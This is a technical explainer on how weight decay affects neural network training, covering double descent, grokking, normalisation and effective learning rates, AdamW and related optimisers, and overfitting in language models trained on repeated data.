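Large networks may not need a weight penalty partly because gradient descent can itself favour small weights. In a linear model, the gradient for each example is a multiple of that example's inputs, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of the training inputs. Suppose the only training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 2. The weights (2, 0), (100, −98) and (1, 1) all fit it, but gradient descent starting from zero can only move along the direction (1, 1), so it arrives at (1, 1). This is the smallest-norm solution, which a very small L2 penalty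 also selects.

Zhang and colleagues tested such smallest-norm solutions on real images, using models that are linear in a fixed set of features. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the model fitted every training label and had a test error of 1.2%, which a penalty did not improve. On CIFAR-10, a model built on 32,000 random filters had a test error of 17%, which an L2 penalty reduced to 15%.

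Small norms explain only part of these results. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the digits with wavelets, the test error halved to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. Jiang and colleagues later found that norms are also poor at ranking deep networks by how well they generalise. In a deep network, it is also much harder to work out which of the many solutions gradient descent tends to find. When Zhang's group republished their work as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), they still thought a full mathematical account was some way off.

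### Double descent

Spare weights can sometimes harm generalisation, however. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) describes how, as a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as the classical theory of overfitting predicts. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, then falls again. The paper calls this pattern double descent.

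In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same curve in convolutional networks and in transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Wrong labels made the peak higher. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the test error of a ResNet18 levelled off near the threshold but did not peak. Randomising some of the labels turned this plateau into a peak. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the test error peaked even with correct labels.

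The threshold depends on the training procedure as well as the number of weights. "Deep Double Descent" therefore defines a procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. Test error peaks where this number is close to the size of the training set. Adding data can sometimes raise test error, because it can move the peak to the size of network in use. In one translation task, some transformers did worse with 18,000 examples than with 4,000. Longer training can also carry a large network through the peak, so that its test error falls, rises and falls again.

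Their intuition is that models do badly at the threshold because only one setting of the parameters fits the data there, and fitting every error in the labels distorts the model. A much larger model has many settings that fit, and gradient descent can find one in which the errors do little damage elsewhere. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a post about the same work on the blog Windows on Theory, illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000. Trained by gradient descent, the polynomial passes through all the training points and still stays close to the true curve.

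In linear regression one can calculate the peak. Suppose there are d independent inputs with variance 1, the true weights w* have squared length ||w*||², and the noise in the targets has variance σ². With n examples and no penalty, the excess error is

σ²d/(n − d − 1) when n is larger than d + 1, and

(1 − n/d)||w*||² + σ²n/(d − n − 1) when n is smaller than d − 1.

Both denominators are small when n is close to d, so they greatly magnify the noise, which is variance in the statistical sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent therefore does not contradict the classical split of error into bias and variance. The variance does not keep rising with size, although the textbook picture assumes that it does.

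### A tuned penalty can remove the peak

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, noticed that most examples of double descent came from models with no penalty or a weak one, and asked whether the best λ would remove the peak. One of their examples has d = 500, ||w*||² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. The excess errors there are approximately:

| Training examples | No penalty | Best L2 penalty |
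|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 490 | 13.6 | 0.40 |
| 510 | 13.9 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Without a penalty, going from 250 examples to 490 makes the model's excess error about eighteen times larger. Near the threshold, the fitted model is far worse than one that always predicts zero, which would have an excess error of 1. With the best penalty, the error falls steadily as examples are added.

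The best λ here is dσ²/||w*||², or 125, for a penalty λ||w||² added to the sum of squared errors. It doesn't depend on the number of examples. This is Krogh and Hertz's optimum again, with the mean squared true weight written as ||w*||²/d.

The proof that the error can't rise is fairly short. With the best λ, the excess error is the average, over random training sets, of

Σ σ²/(γᵢ² + λ)

where the γᵢ are the singular values of the table of inputs, which measure how strongly the data determine the weights in each of d directions. Adding an example can raise a singular value but never lower one, so every term stays the same or falls. The formula also shows what the penalty does at the threshold. Some γᵢ are close to zero there, and without λ in the denominator the noise contributes σ²/γᵢ² in those directions, which can be enormous. With λ, no term can exceed σ²/λ.

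Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar result for model size. If the model is trained on a random d-dimensional projection of a longer list of inputs, and λ is set to its best value for each d, a larger model is never worse on average. They also prove that more data does not hurt when λ is larger than the best value. So in this setting, too strong a penalty may perform worse than the best one, but does not bring back the peak.

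These proofs assume Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the group only conjecture that tuned ridge regression improves steadily with more data. They also give a counterexample in which it doesn't. In it, one input predicts the target exactly and the other has very noisy targets, so the first needs almost no penalty and the second needs a large one. The same λ has to be used for both, and the expected error rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two.

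For neural networks there is no proof, only experiments. "Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent" reports results for five-layer convolutional networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR-100 with several values of λ. With no penalty or a weak one, test error peaked at an intermediate width. With the best λ for each width, it was "largely monotonic", meaning it mostly fell as the networks grew. No single λ was best for every width, so an engineer who tunes λ on a small network and keeps it for a large one may lose some of the benefit.

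Other restraints can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, reports that the peak appears when training uses neither early stopping nor regularisation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that common training practices such as early stopping may explain why studies of language models of increasing size generally show no such peak. If so, double descent is more useful as a warning about untuned models than as a description of most networks in use. The theory is complete only for simple models, and a full account of double descent is still missing, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

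### Grokking

In the random-label experiments, a network reached its final state fairly soon after fitting the training data. In some other tasks it takes longer, and weight decay can then make a large difference. Power and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2022 and called it grokking. They trained a small transformer on tables of arithmetic with remainders. One task was division modulo 97, where a/b is the number that leaves a remainder of a when multiplied by b and divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They gave the network each number only as an arbitrary symbol and trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations.

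The network was trained on half of the equations and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy on that half came close to perfect only after nearly a million. Anyone watching the test accuracy would have had good reason to stop training long before then.

Power and colleagues then compared ways of training on another task, combining permutations of five objects, with a limit of 100,000 steps. Weight decay helped the most, more than halving the number of training equations needed for generalisation compared with most of the alternatives. This comparison measures the data needed within a fixed number of steps, not the delay before generalisation. The two are related, though, because they found that networks trained on smaller sets take longer to generalise.

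A common explanation is that the network can fit the training equations either by memorising each answer or by learning a rule that produces them all. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found such a rule in a small transformer trained on modular addition. The network had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation. Memorising comes first because it is quicker to learn. But each additional memorised equation needs more weight, while the rule needs the same weight however many equations it covers. Once the training loss is close to zero, the data have little effect on the weights, and the penalty slowly moves the network towards the solution that needs less weight.

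The rate at which weights shrink also gives a rough estimate of the delay. A weight that the data no longer support is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to fall to a third of its size. With η = 0.001, this is 1,000 steps for λ = 1 and 100,000 steps for λ = 0.01.

Varma and colleagues tested the explanation in 2023. If the weight penalty for memorising grows with the training set and the penalty for the rule doesn't, memorising should incur the smaller penalty below some critical size. A network that has already learned the rule should then lose it if training continues on a small enough set. They observed this and called it "ungrokking". The result is good evidence for the explanation, because few people would have expected a network to forget a perfect rule while training on correct examples.

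Weight decay isn't the only cause of grokking, though. In Power and colleagues' comparison, some networks generalised without it when they had a large share of the equations to train on. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking in a two-layer network with plain gradient descent and no penalty. They instead attribute the delay to the network first fitting the data while its hidden units barely change, and only later learning features that suit the task. Each explanation may be right for different networks.

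Wang and colleagues describe the delay more generally, as occurring when the training error becomes small before the learned function has stopped oscillating between the training inputs. Their theorem assumes weight decay, so it doesn't cover Kumar and colleagues' case. Grokking appears mostly in small, artificial tasks with an exact rule to find, so it would be risky to infer from it that an ordinary image network needs a strong penalty.

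### Weight decay and low-rank matrices

Weight decay tends to lower the rank of a network's weight matrices. The rank is the number of independent directions that a matrix passes on, which equals the number of its singular values above zero, so a matrix with singular values of 3, 1 and 0 has rank 2. Galanti and colleagues showed in 2022, in theory and in experiments, that training on small batches with weight decay pushes matrices towards low rank, and that stronger weight decay increases this effect.

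It is not obvious why an L2 penalty should do this, since in a single layer it never brings a weight quite to zero. The answer is that layers multiply. Take a linear network with two layers, and suppose that along one direction their weights are a and b, so that together they multiply the input by p = ab. If the best multiplier without a penalty is s, and the input has variance 1, the objective is

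½(ab − s)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

For a given product p, the smallest value of a² + b² is 2|p|, reached when a and b are equal in size. The penalty on the two weights therefore acts as λ|p|, an L1 penalty on their product. For positive s, the solution is p = s − λ if s is larger than λ, and p = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the best multipliers in three directions are 3, 1 and 0.2.

| λ | One layer | Two layers | Rank with two layers |
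|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, 0.2 | 3, 1, 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2, 0.67, 0.13 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.04 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A moderate penalty removes the weakest direction and keeps most of the strongest. This helps the network on new data if the weak direction is noise, but hurts if it is a faint but real pattern. A strong penalty removes all three directions, so the two-layer network gives the same output for every input. Further training with the same λ can't recover them, because the gradient is zero when a and b are both zero. The one-layer model still keeps the three directions in their original proportions.

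Real networks are not linear, so the exact thresholds do not carry over. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tracked the singular values and directions of weight matrices during training, in image, speech and language networks and in grokking. He argues that low-rank dynamics connect grokking, memorisation and the effects of regularisation, which earlier work had mostly treated separately. But he notes that researchers only partly understand how the theory of ridge regression extends to neural networks with weight decay.

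## How does weight decay work with modern layers and optimisers?

Ridge regression reduces overfitting because shrinking the weights changes the model's predictions. In many modern networks, shrinking the weights in front of a normalisation layer doesn't change the predictions, because the layer cancels the weights' overall scale. Weight decay still improves these networks, mostly because it changes how fast they learn.

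### Layers that cancel the size of the weights

A normalisation layer brings the numbers passing through a network to a standard scale. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, takes a unit's weighted sums over the current batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the sums for three pictures are 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 0.82, so the layer outputs −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the unit's weights double, the sums become 2, 4 and 6, but their mean and standard deviation also double, so the output stays the same. Multiplying the weights by any positive number also leaves the output unchanged, a property known as scale invariance.

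van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, drew the consequence for the L2 penalty. Halving all the weights in front of a normalisation layer cuts their penalty to a quarter and changes no prediction. The penalty on those weights can therefore get as close to zero as one likes while the network computes the same function, so it can't favour a simple function over a complicated one. He concluded that an L2 penalty has no regularising effect when combined with normalisation.

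The cancellation is incomplete in some networks. The last layer usually has no normalisation after it. Layer normalisation, which many transformers use, works across all the units of a layer for each example separately, so it cancels only a factor common to the layer's whole weight matrix. Transformers as a whole are not exactly scale-invariant.

If weight decay worked only by simplifying the function, it should help most in networks without normalisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, trained two image networks both ways on CIFAR-10. With ordinary gradient descent on small batches and no altered copies of the pictures, the test accuracies were:

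| Network | Batch normalisation | Without weight decay | With | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | no | 83.20% | 84.87% | 1.67 |
| VGG16 | yes | 86.99% | 88.85% | 1.86 |
| ResNet32 | no | 85.47% | 86.63% | 1.16 |
| ResNet32 | yes | 86.13% | 90.65% | 4.52 |

The largest gain came in a network that the penalty could hardly constrain. On CIFAR-100, the group then applied weight decay to only some layers. Most of the improvement came from decay on the normalised layers, while decay on the last layer, the only one without normalisation, made no visible difference.

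### How fast the weights turn

The predictions depend on the direction of a scale-invariant weight vector, not its length. Weight decay acts on the length, which determines how fast the direction changes.

Let L(w) be the loss as a function of such a vector. Scale invariance means that L(rw) = L(w) for every positive r. Moving along w leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Differentiating L(rw) = L(w) with respect to w gives r∇L(rw) = ∇L(w), so doubling w halves the gradient. If G is the length of the gradient at the unit vector in the direction of w, its length at w is G/||w||.

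A step of gradient descent therefore has length ηG/||w|| and is at right angles to a vector of length ||w||. It turns that vector by about

ηG/||w||² radians.

Van Laarhoven called η/||w||² the effective learning rate. A vector that doubles in length learns four times more slowly.

The step also makes the vector longer, because it is the short side of a right-angled triangle whose hypotenuse is the new vector. By Pythagoras' theorem the squared length grows by η²G²/||w||². Weight decay multiplies the length by 1 − ηλ, which takes about 2ηλ||w||² off the squared length. Growth and decay balance when

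2ηλ||w||² = η²G²/||w||², or ||w||² = G√(η/(2λ)).

Putting this length into the formula for the angle gives

√(2ηλ) radians per step.

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 that is 0.01 radian, a little over half a degree. G has dropped out, so units with large gradients and units with small ones end up turning at the same speed. A larger λ makes the weights shorter and the turning faster, which is nearly the opposite of what one expects from a restraint. Without weight decay nothing offsets the growth, and learning gradually slows towards a halt. (The summary table in van Laarhoven's paper prints the balanced rate as √(η/λ), but his own formulas lead to √(ηλ).)

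Zhang and colleagues measured this slowdown. In a network trained without weight decay, the effective learning rate fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs, before any scheduled reduction. With weight decay, it stayed roughly constant between scheduled reductions. They then trained a network without decay and, after each epoch, rescaled the weights of every normalised layer to the length they had at the same epoch in a run with decay. Rescaling leaves the network's predictions unchanged at that moment and affects only how fast those layers learn afterwards. It removed almost all of the difference in test accuracy between training with and without decay, and adding weight decay to the last layer removed the rest. Because the rescaled layers had no penalty, this is strong evidence that weight decay helps them mainly by keeping their effective learning rate from falling.

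Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, extended the calculation to other optimisers, assuming that the random choice of batches dominates the gradients. With momentum, where each step carries over a share α of the previous one, the angle becomes √(2ηλ/(1 + α)). With α = 0.9, the angle in the example above is 0.007 radian. They measured the turning in a ResNet-50 and in a version of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) modified to make its units scale-invariant. The scale-invariant layers settled at the predicted speeds. The last layer of the ResNet-50, which is not scale-invariant, turned more slowly. In an unmodified GPT-2, the speeds were often close to the predictions.

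If weight decay works by controlling how fast each unit's weight vector turns, an optimiser that sets this speed directly should not need weight decay. Kosson and colleagues built an optimiser that keeps each vector at a fixed length and turns it by the predicted angle on average. They compared it with AdamW using the same settings.

| Task and network | AdamW | AdamW, λ = 0 | Turning set directly |
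|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 (accuracy) | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet, small vision transformer (accuracy) | 72.1% | 69.3% | 71.3% |
| Web text, GPT-2 (loss, lower is better) | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |
| German–English translation, small transformer (BLEU score) | 34.6 | 34.6 | 20.0 |

The failure on translation fits the theory. The scores were identical with and without the penalty, which suggests it was too weak for the weights to reach their balanced length during training. Forcing the weights to turn at the balanced speed from the start made the network learn far too slowly. Light tuning of λ raised the translation score to 34.7, and similar tuning brought the vision transformer to 72.5%.

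With AdamW, the balance takes on the order of 1/(2ηλ) steps to establish, or 5,000 with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. Until then, the starting length of the weights determines how fast they turn. Kosson and colleagues suspect that this is partly why engineers begin training with a gradually rising learning rate. Their own optimiser gained little from such a warm-up.

Accuracy can depend on η and λ separately, not only on their product ηλ, so engineers may need to tune both. In van Laarhoven's experiments the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ, but when Kosson and colleagues held the product at 0.0005 and varied the two factors, accuracy changed noticeably. Biases normally have no weight decay, so the size of their steps depends on η alone, and λ partly determines how fast the weights learn compared with the biases.

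### L2 inside Adam, and AdamW

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's step by the square root of that average. A weight with small gradients therefore takes steps about as large as one with big gradients. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient λw goes through the same division. Writing D for the list of divisors, one per weight, and leaving out momentum, the step is

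w ← w − η(∇loss + λw)/D.

If two weights both equal 1, their divisors are 0.1 and 10, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, then the penalty subtracts 0.0001 from the first weight and 0.000001 from the second. The second weight, which has the larger gradients, decays a hundred times more slowly, although λ is the same for both.

AdamW leaves the decay out of the division:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇loss/D.

Both weights now lose 0.00001. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is no longer gradient descent on the loss plus an L2 penalty. Because D changes during training, it corresponds only approximately to a penalty that scales each squared weight in proportion to its divisor D, so weights with larger gradients are penalised more heavily. In their experiments, decoupled decay did better than an L2 penalty wherever the two differed, which agrees with what Loshchilov and Hutter reported when they proposed AdamW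 in 2017.

Kosson and colleagues think AdamW's advantage comes mainly from letting all layers learn at a similar speed. Under AdamW, the balanced angle is √(2ηλ) times a constant that depends only on the momentum setting. With an L2 penalty inside Adam, the angle also depends on gradient size, and a scale-invariant layer with gradients eight times as large turns half as fast. After they tuned η and λ for both methods on a ResNet-18, AdamW was ahead by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10. The layers turned at similar speeds under AdamW, but their speeds differed by a factor of about 30 under Adam with an L2 penalty. Learning rates would have to differ by a factor of about 1,000 to produce such a spread. When they forced the layers to turn equally fast, Adam with the L2 penalty roughly caught up.

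The meaning of λ varies even between versions of AdamW. PyTorch, a software library, shrinks the weights by ηλ at each step, as in the formula above. The original version shrinks them by λ times a schedule that doesn't include η. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, PyTorch removes 0.01% of each weight per step, while the original formula would remove 10% per step at the schedule's peak.

### A bound on the weights

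AdamW does have its own, unusual objective, according to an argument by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025). AdamW's step is w ← w − η(u + λw), where u is the rescaled gradient, so the weights can stop changing only where u = −λw. At that point no entry of u exceeds 1 in absolute value, because dividing a steady gradient by its own typical size gives 1 or −1. No weight can therefore exceed 1/λ in absolute value. This suggests that AdamW minimises the original loss while keeping every weight within that limit, with no penalty on the size of weights below it.

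A single weight w shows how AdamW's weight decay differs from an L2 penalty. Let the loss be ½(w − s)² and λ = 0.1. Gradient descent with an L2 penalty ends at s/1.1, which is 2.73 if s is 3 and 18.2 if s is 20. AdamW, if it comes to rest, ends at about 3 if s is 3 and at 10 if s is 20.

Chen and colleagues note that they cannot establish this convergence for AdamW, because they know of no Lyapunov function for it, meaning a quantity that provably keeps falling during training. The bound is probably also too loose to matter in many runs. In Kosson and colleagues' noise-dominated model, the typical size of a weight under AdamW is √(η/(2λ)). With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 0.07, compared with a bound of 10. The balance between noise and decay would then keep the weights well below the bound.

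For Muon, a newer optimiser, the corresponding limit applies to whole weight matrices. Muon replaces the averaged gradient of a weight matrix with a matrix that has the same singular directions and all its non-zero singular values set to 1. The spectral norm of u is then 1, so by the same reasoning, if training converges to a fixed point, the weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1/λ. This bound limits how far a layer can stretch a change in its input, which is closer to a guarantee of robustness than anything an L2 penalty offers. It interests researchers who build Lipschitz-bounded transformers, whose output can change by no more than a fixed multiple of any change in the input. But with λ = 0.1, one matrix can still stretch a change by a factor of 10, and three in a row by a factor of 1,000.

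### Is weight decay a regulariser at all?

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) claim that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", meaning that it doesn't help by changing which function minimises the training objective. They tested this separately on image networks trained on the same pictures many times and on a language model trained on its text about once.

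The image experiments used a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Some runs began with a large learning rate and others with a small one, and all switched to the same low rate after 250 epochs. Runs with the same λ ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same value of the penalised objective. Their test errors still differed, and only runs that began with a large learning rate reached the best results, so the objective alone can't explain the difference.

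Their own explanation starts from the usual loss for classification, cross-entropy. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering this loss by enlarging its weights, which makes all its scores more extreme. As the loss approaches zero, so do the gradients and the random differences between the gradients of different batches. Weight decay stops the growth, so the loss stays higher and the noise persists. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the noise then acts like an additional penalty,

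ησ²||J||²,

where σ measures the strength of the noise and J, the Jacobian, contains the rates at which the network's outputs change when its weights change. On Tiny-ImageNet the test error was lowest when ηλ was near 0.005, however they split the product between the two factors, and the norm of J fell steadily as the product rose.

They have no proof of this, and one result fits it poorly. The norm of J behaved as predicted when they averaged the weights over the last part of training. When they instead lowered the learning rate, as most engineers do, larger initial learning rates led to a larger norm. They suggest that lowering the rate changes the noise, which changes the penalty. J measures sensitivity to the weights, not to the input, so a small norm does not by itself make a network hard to attack.

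Their language model was a GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on web text for 50,000 steps. Training loss and test loss were almost equal even without weight decay, so there was no overfitting to reduce. But runs with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 ended with a lower training loss than runs without decay. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2022, with a difference of about 0.02. A penalty added to the loss lowered training loss as well as AdamW's decoupled decay did, so AdamW's advantage on image networks may not extend to other networks.

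The reason is again the effective learning rate, which for Adam is roughly η/||w||. Smaller weights make each step relatively larger, which moves the network away from its random starting point faster but also adds more noise. The runs with decay therefore had a higher loss than the others for most of training, and a lower one only near the end, when the schedule reduced the learning rate and therefore the noise. D'Angelo and colleagues checked this by training without weight decay on a learning-rate schedule that reproduced the effective learning rate of the runs with decay, and the loss followed the same course throughout.

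It did so only in float32, a number format that stores 23 binary digits of each fraction. Most language models train in bfloat16, which stores 7, and the matched run diverged halfway in that format. With longer passages of text and a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without weight decay diverged late in training and never recovered, while those with decay were stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented the divergence but slowed training. Kosson and colleagues also saw GPT-2 diverge without weight decay.

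"Never" is too strong. The same paper's conclusion says "seldom", and D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small. Language models trained on each text only once hardly overfit, so they can't be used to test whether weight decay reduces overfitting, and 2026 results from models trained repeatedly on the same data are evidence against the claim. For the image networks, the dispute is partly about wording. Weight decay lowered their error on new pictures, although they still classified every training picture correctly. Users may not care whether the improvement came through the objective or through the noise.

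### Training at the edge of stability

Instability can be milder than divergence. Saether and colleagues studied a case in which the loss fluctuates but still falls on average.

Sharpness means the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. If the loss along that direction is (S/2)x², a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so x shrinks only if S is below 2/η. With η = 0.02 this limit is 100. At S = 99 the factor is −0.98, so x changes sign at each step and slowly shrinks in size, while at S = 101 the factor is −1.02 and x grows. Earlier work found that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches the limit and then hovers around it, a regime known as the edge of stability. An L2 penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so one would expect the limit on the unpenalised loss's sharpness to drop by only λ.

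In small networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, weight decay always slowed the rise in sharpness. In convolutional networks, the sharpness still reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, but weight decay damped its oscillations. In fully connected networks, a penalty above a critical strength made the sharpness settle much lower. With η and the penalty strength λ both at 0.02, it settled near 80 instead of the expected 99.98, and test loss did not get worse.

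Saether and colleagues trace the difference to how sharpness depends on the size of the weights. Training on the data increases sharpness. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, which counteracts this increase if shrinking the weights reduces sharpness. This effect became strong enough to stop the increase before the usual limit in the fully connected networks, but not in the convolutional ones for any λ they tried. Why the two types differ is still unknown.

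The loss rose on many individual steps even at a sharpness of 80, which is low enough to suggest smooth training, so low sharpness is not a reliable sign of stability. When sharpness was lower, the outputs also reacted less to changes in the weights, similar to the fall in J that D'Angelo and colleagues observed. All these runs computed each gradient on the full training set, and the analysis does not yet extend to language models, which train on small batches with adaptive optimisers.

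### Decaying only some of the weights

Ordinary weight decay sometimes works against the optimiser. When the optimiser makes a weight larger to fit the data, decay undoes part of the increase. Chen and colleagues proposed cautious weight decay, which shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's step is already moving it towards zero. The change takes one line of code and adds no new settings.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with this rule settles where the gradient of the original loss is zero, so the decay no longer shifts the solution. Among solutions that fit equally well, training keeps moving as long as it can shrink some weights without enlarging others. This is a weaker preference for small weights than an L2 penalty gives. In the earlier case of a single training example with inputs (1, 1) and target 2, cautious decay starting from the weights (100,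 −98) would shrink both until it reached (2, 0). It would stop there because making the first weight smaller would require a larger second one. A very small L2 penalty would continue to (1, 1).

The main test was a language model with a billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The validation losses, measured on held-out text, were:

| Decay rule | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
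| None | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Ordinary, tuned λ | 2.65 | 2.51 |
| Cautious, same λ | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Random choice of weights, same share as cautious | 2.82 | 2.73 |

The random rule shows that the gain doesn't come simply from applying less decay. Oddly, though, random decay did worse than no decay, while ordinary decay did better, and the theory doesn't obviously explain why. The benefit also varies a lot. On a model with 338 million weights, in different software and on different text, cautious decay lowered AdamW's loss only from 3.014 to 3.006. On ImageNet it raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points across three networks and three optimisers.

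Chen and colleagues also tracked the size of the weights in a model with 986 million parameters. The weights were smallest with ordinary decay, largest with no decay, and in between with cautious decay, which gave the lowest loss of the three.

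## How much does weight decay reduce overfitting in language models?

How much weight decay reduces overfitting in language models depends mostly on how often training repeats the same text. A model trained on each token once overfits little, so weight decay mainly affects how training proceeds. When text is scarce and training repeats it many times, models do overfit, and weight decay much stronger than usual can remove a large part of the overfitting.

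### One pass or many

In a single pass over the training data, every batch of text is new to the model. Training computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights on it, so the training loss is in effect a test loss. This is why D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap between training and test loss in their GPT-2, even without weight decay.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, compared the effect of weight decay on fresh and repeated data. They trained billion-parameter autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it. Some models saw 96 billion different tokens once, and others saw one billion tokens 96 times, so the amount of training was the same. In the single pass, weight decay didn't help, and the models learned faster without it. In the repeated runs, removing weight decay made both the validation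 loss and the benchmark scores much worse.

D'Angelo and colleagues found a slightly lower final loss with weight decay in nearly single-pass training, so the two groups disagree, but the effect is small. Ni and colleagues still advise keeping some weight decay, because the weights grew without it and large values can cause numerical problems in bfloat16.

Engineers repeat text in training because they are running short of it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation spent on pre-training (the initial training on general text) grows fourfold a year. Repetition helps a great deal at first. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a loss of 5.30 after one pass over 100 million tokens, and 3.34 after 16 passes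 with strong weight decay.

These losses are in nats. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and lower is better for both. A loss of 5.30 is a perplexity of about 200, and a loss of 3.34 is a perplexity of about 28.

### A formula for the cost of repetition

The most detailed measurements come from Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. They used AdamW with a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, the usual value for language models, then repeated the study with λ = 1.0 without changing the learning rate or other settings.

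For single-epoch runs they used an established formula, the Chinchilla law, in which the loss falls towards a floor as the model and the dataset grow. They then used it to predict the loss of multi-epoch runs as if the repeated tokens were new. The real losses were higher, and the shortfall grew with the number of epochs and the size of the model and shrank with the amount of unique text. Their simplest formula adds one term for this:

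loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P · R · N/U

N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens, R the number of epochs after the first, and D = U(1 + R) the total number of tokens processed. E is the minimum loss. The fourth term is the loss added by overfitting, and P is the only constant in it. Repeating tokens therefore lowers the third term, as new tokens would, but also raises the fourth.

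For a model with a billion parameters trained for six epochs on 250 million unique tokens, R is 5 and N/U is 4, so the overfitting term is 20P. With λ = 0.1, Lovelace and colleagues estimate P at 0.023, which makes the term 0.46 nats. With λ = 1.0, their estimate of P is about 70% lower, at 0.0071, and the term falls to 0.14 nats.

Strong decay also changes the other constants, and not for the better. They fitted the formula at four values of λ, and working the same example through with each set of constants gives:

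| λ | Loss if all 1.5 billion tokens were new | Overfitting term, 20P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.87 | 0.46 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 0.26 | 3.12 |
| 1.0 | 2.92 | 0.14 | 3.06 |
| 3.0 | 3.34 | 0.02 | 3.36 |

As in the ridge regression example, a moderate penalty does best. At λ = 3.0 the model hardly overfits, but it is slightly worse than with the usual λ.

The example extrapolates from the formula, since the billion-parameter models used to fit it trained for only one epoch. However, Lovelace and colleagues later trained a model of about this size on 250 million tokens for six epochs with λ = 1.0, and its loss was 3.01, close to the 3.06 in the table.

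Using one constant is a simplification, but the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs at λ = 0.1. A 2023 formula by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which repeated tokens lose their value but never increase the loss, accounts for 58%. A version with four constants accounts for 99%, and in it the damage grows faster than the number of extra epochs. For the example, this version gives 0.41 and 0.11 nats instead of 0.46 and 0.14, so the conclusion about weight decay hardly changes. The conclusion also doesn't seem to depend on the text, since P at λ = 0.1 was only 5% lower on a more heavily filtered collection of educational pages.

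The usual λ may have so little effect here partly because the runs are short. Six epochs of 250 million tokens take about 23,000 steps at the batch size used, and the learning rate starts at 0.0002 and falls. In that time, a weight that the data do not support would lose about a fifth of its size at λ = 0.1 and more than nine tenths at λ = 1.0.

The results are evidence against D'Angelo and colleagues' claim that weight decay is never useful as a regulariser. They don't quite refute it, because stronger decay also makes the weights change direction faster, and nobody matched the effective learning rates across these runs.

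### When strong decay is worth its cost

With a single epoch there is no overfitting term, so strong weight decay only raises the loss. Lovelace and colleagues found that λ = 1.0 gave a higher loss than λ = 0.1 at every budget when each token appeared once. For a model with 250 million parameters and 5 billion new tokens, their constants give a loss of 2.99 at λ = 1.0 and 2.85 at λ = 0.1.

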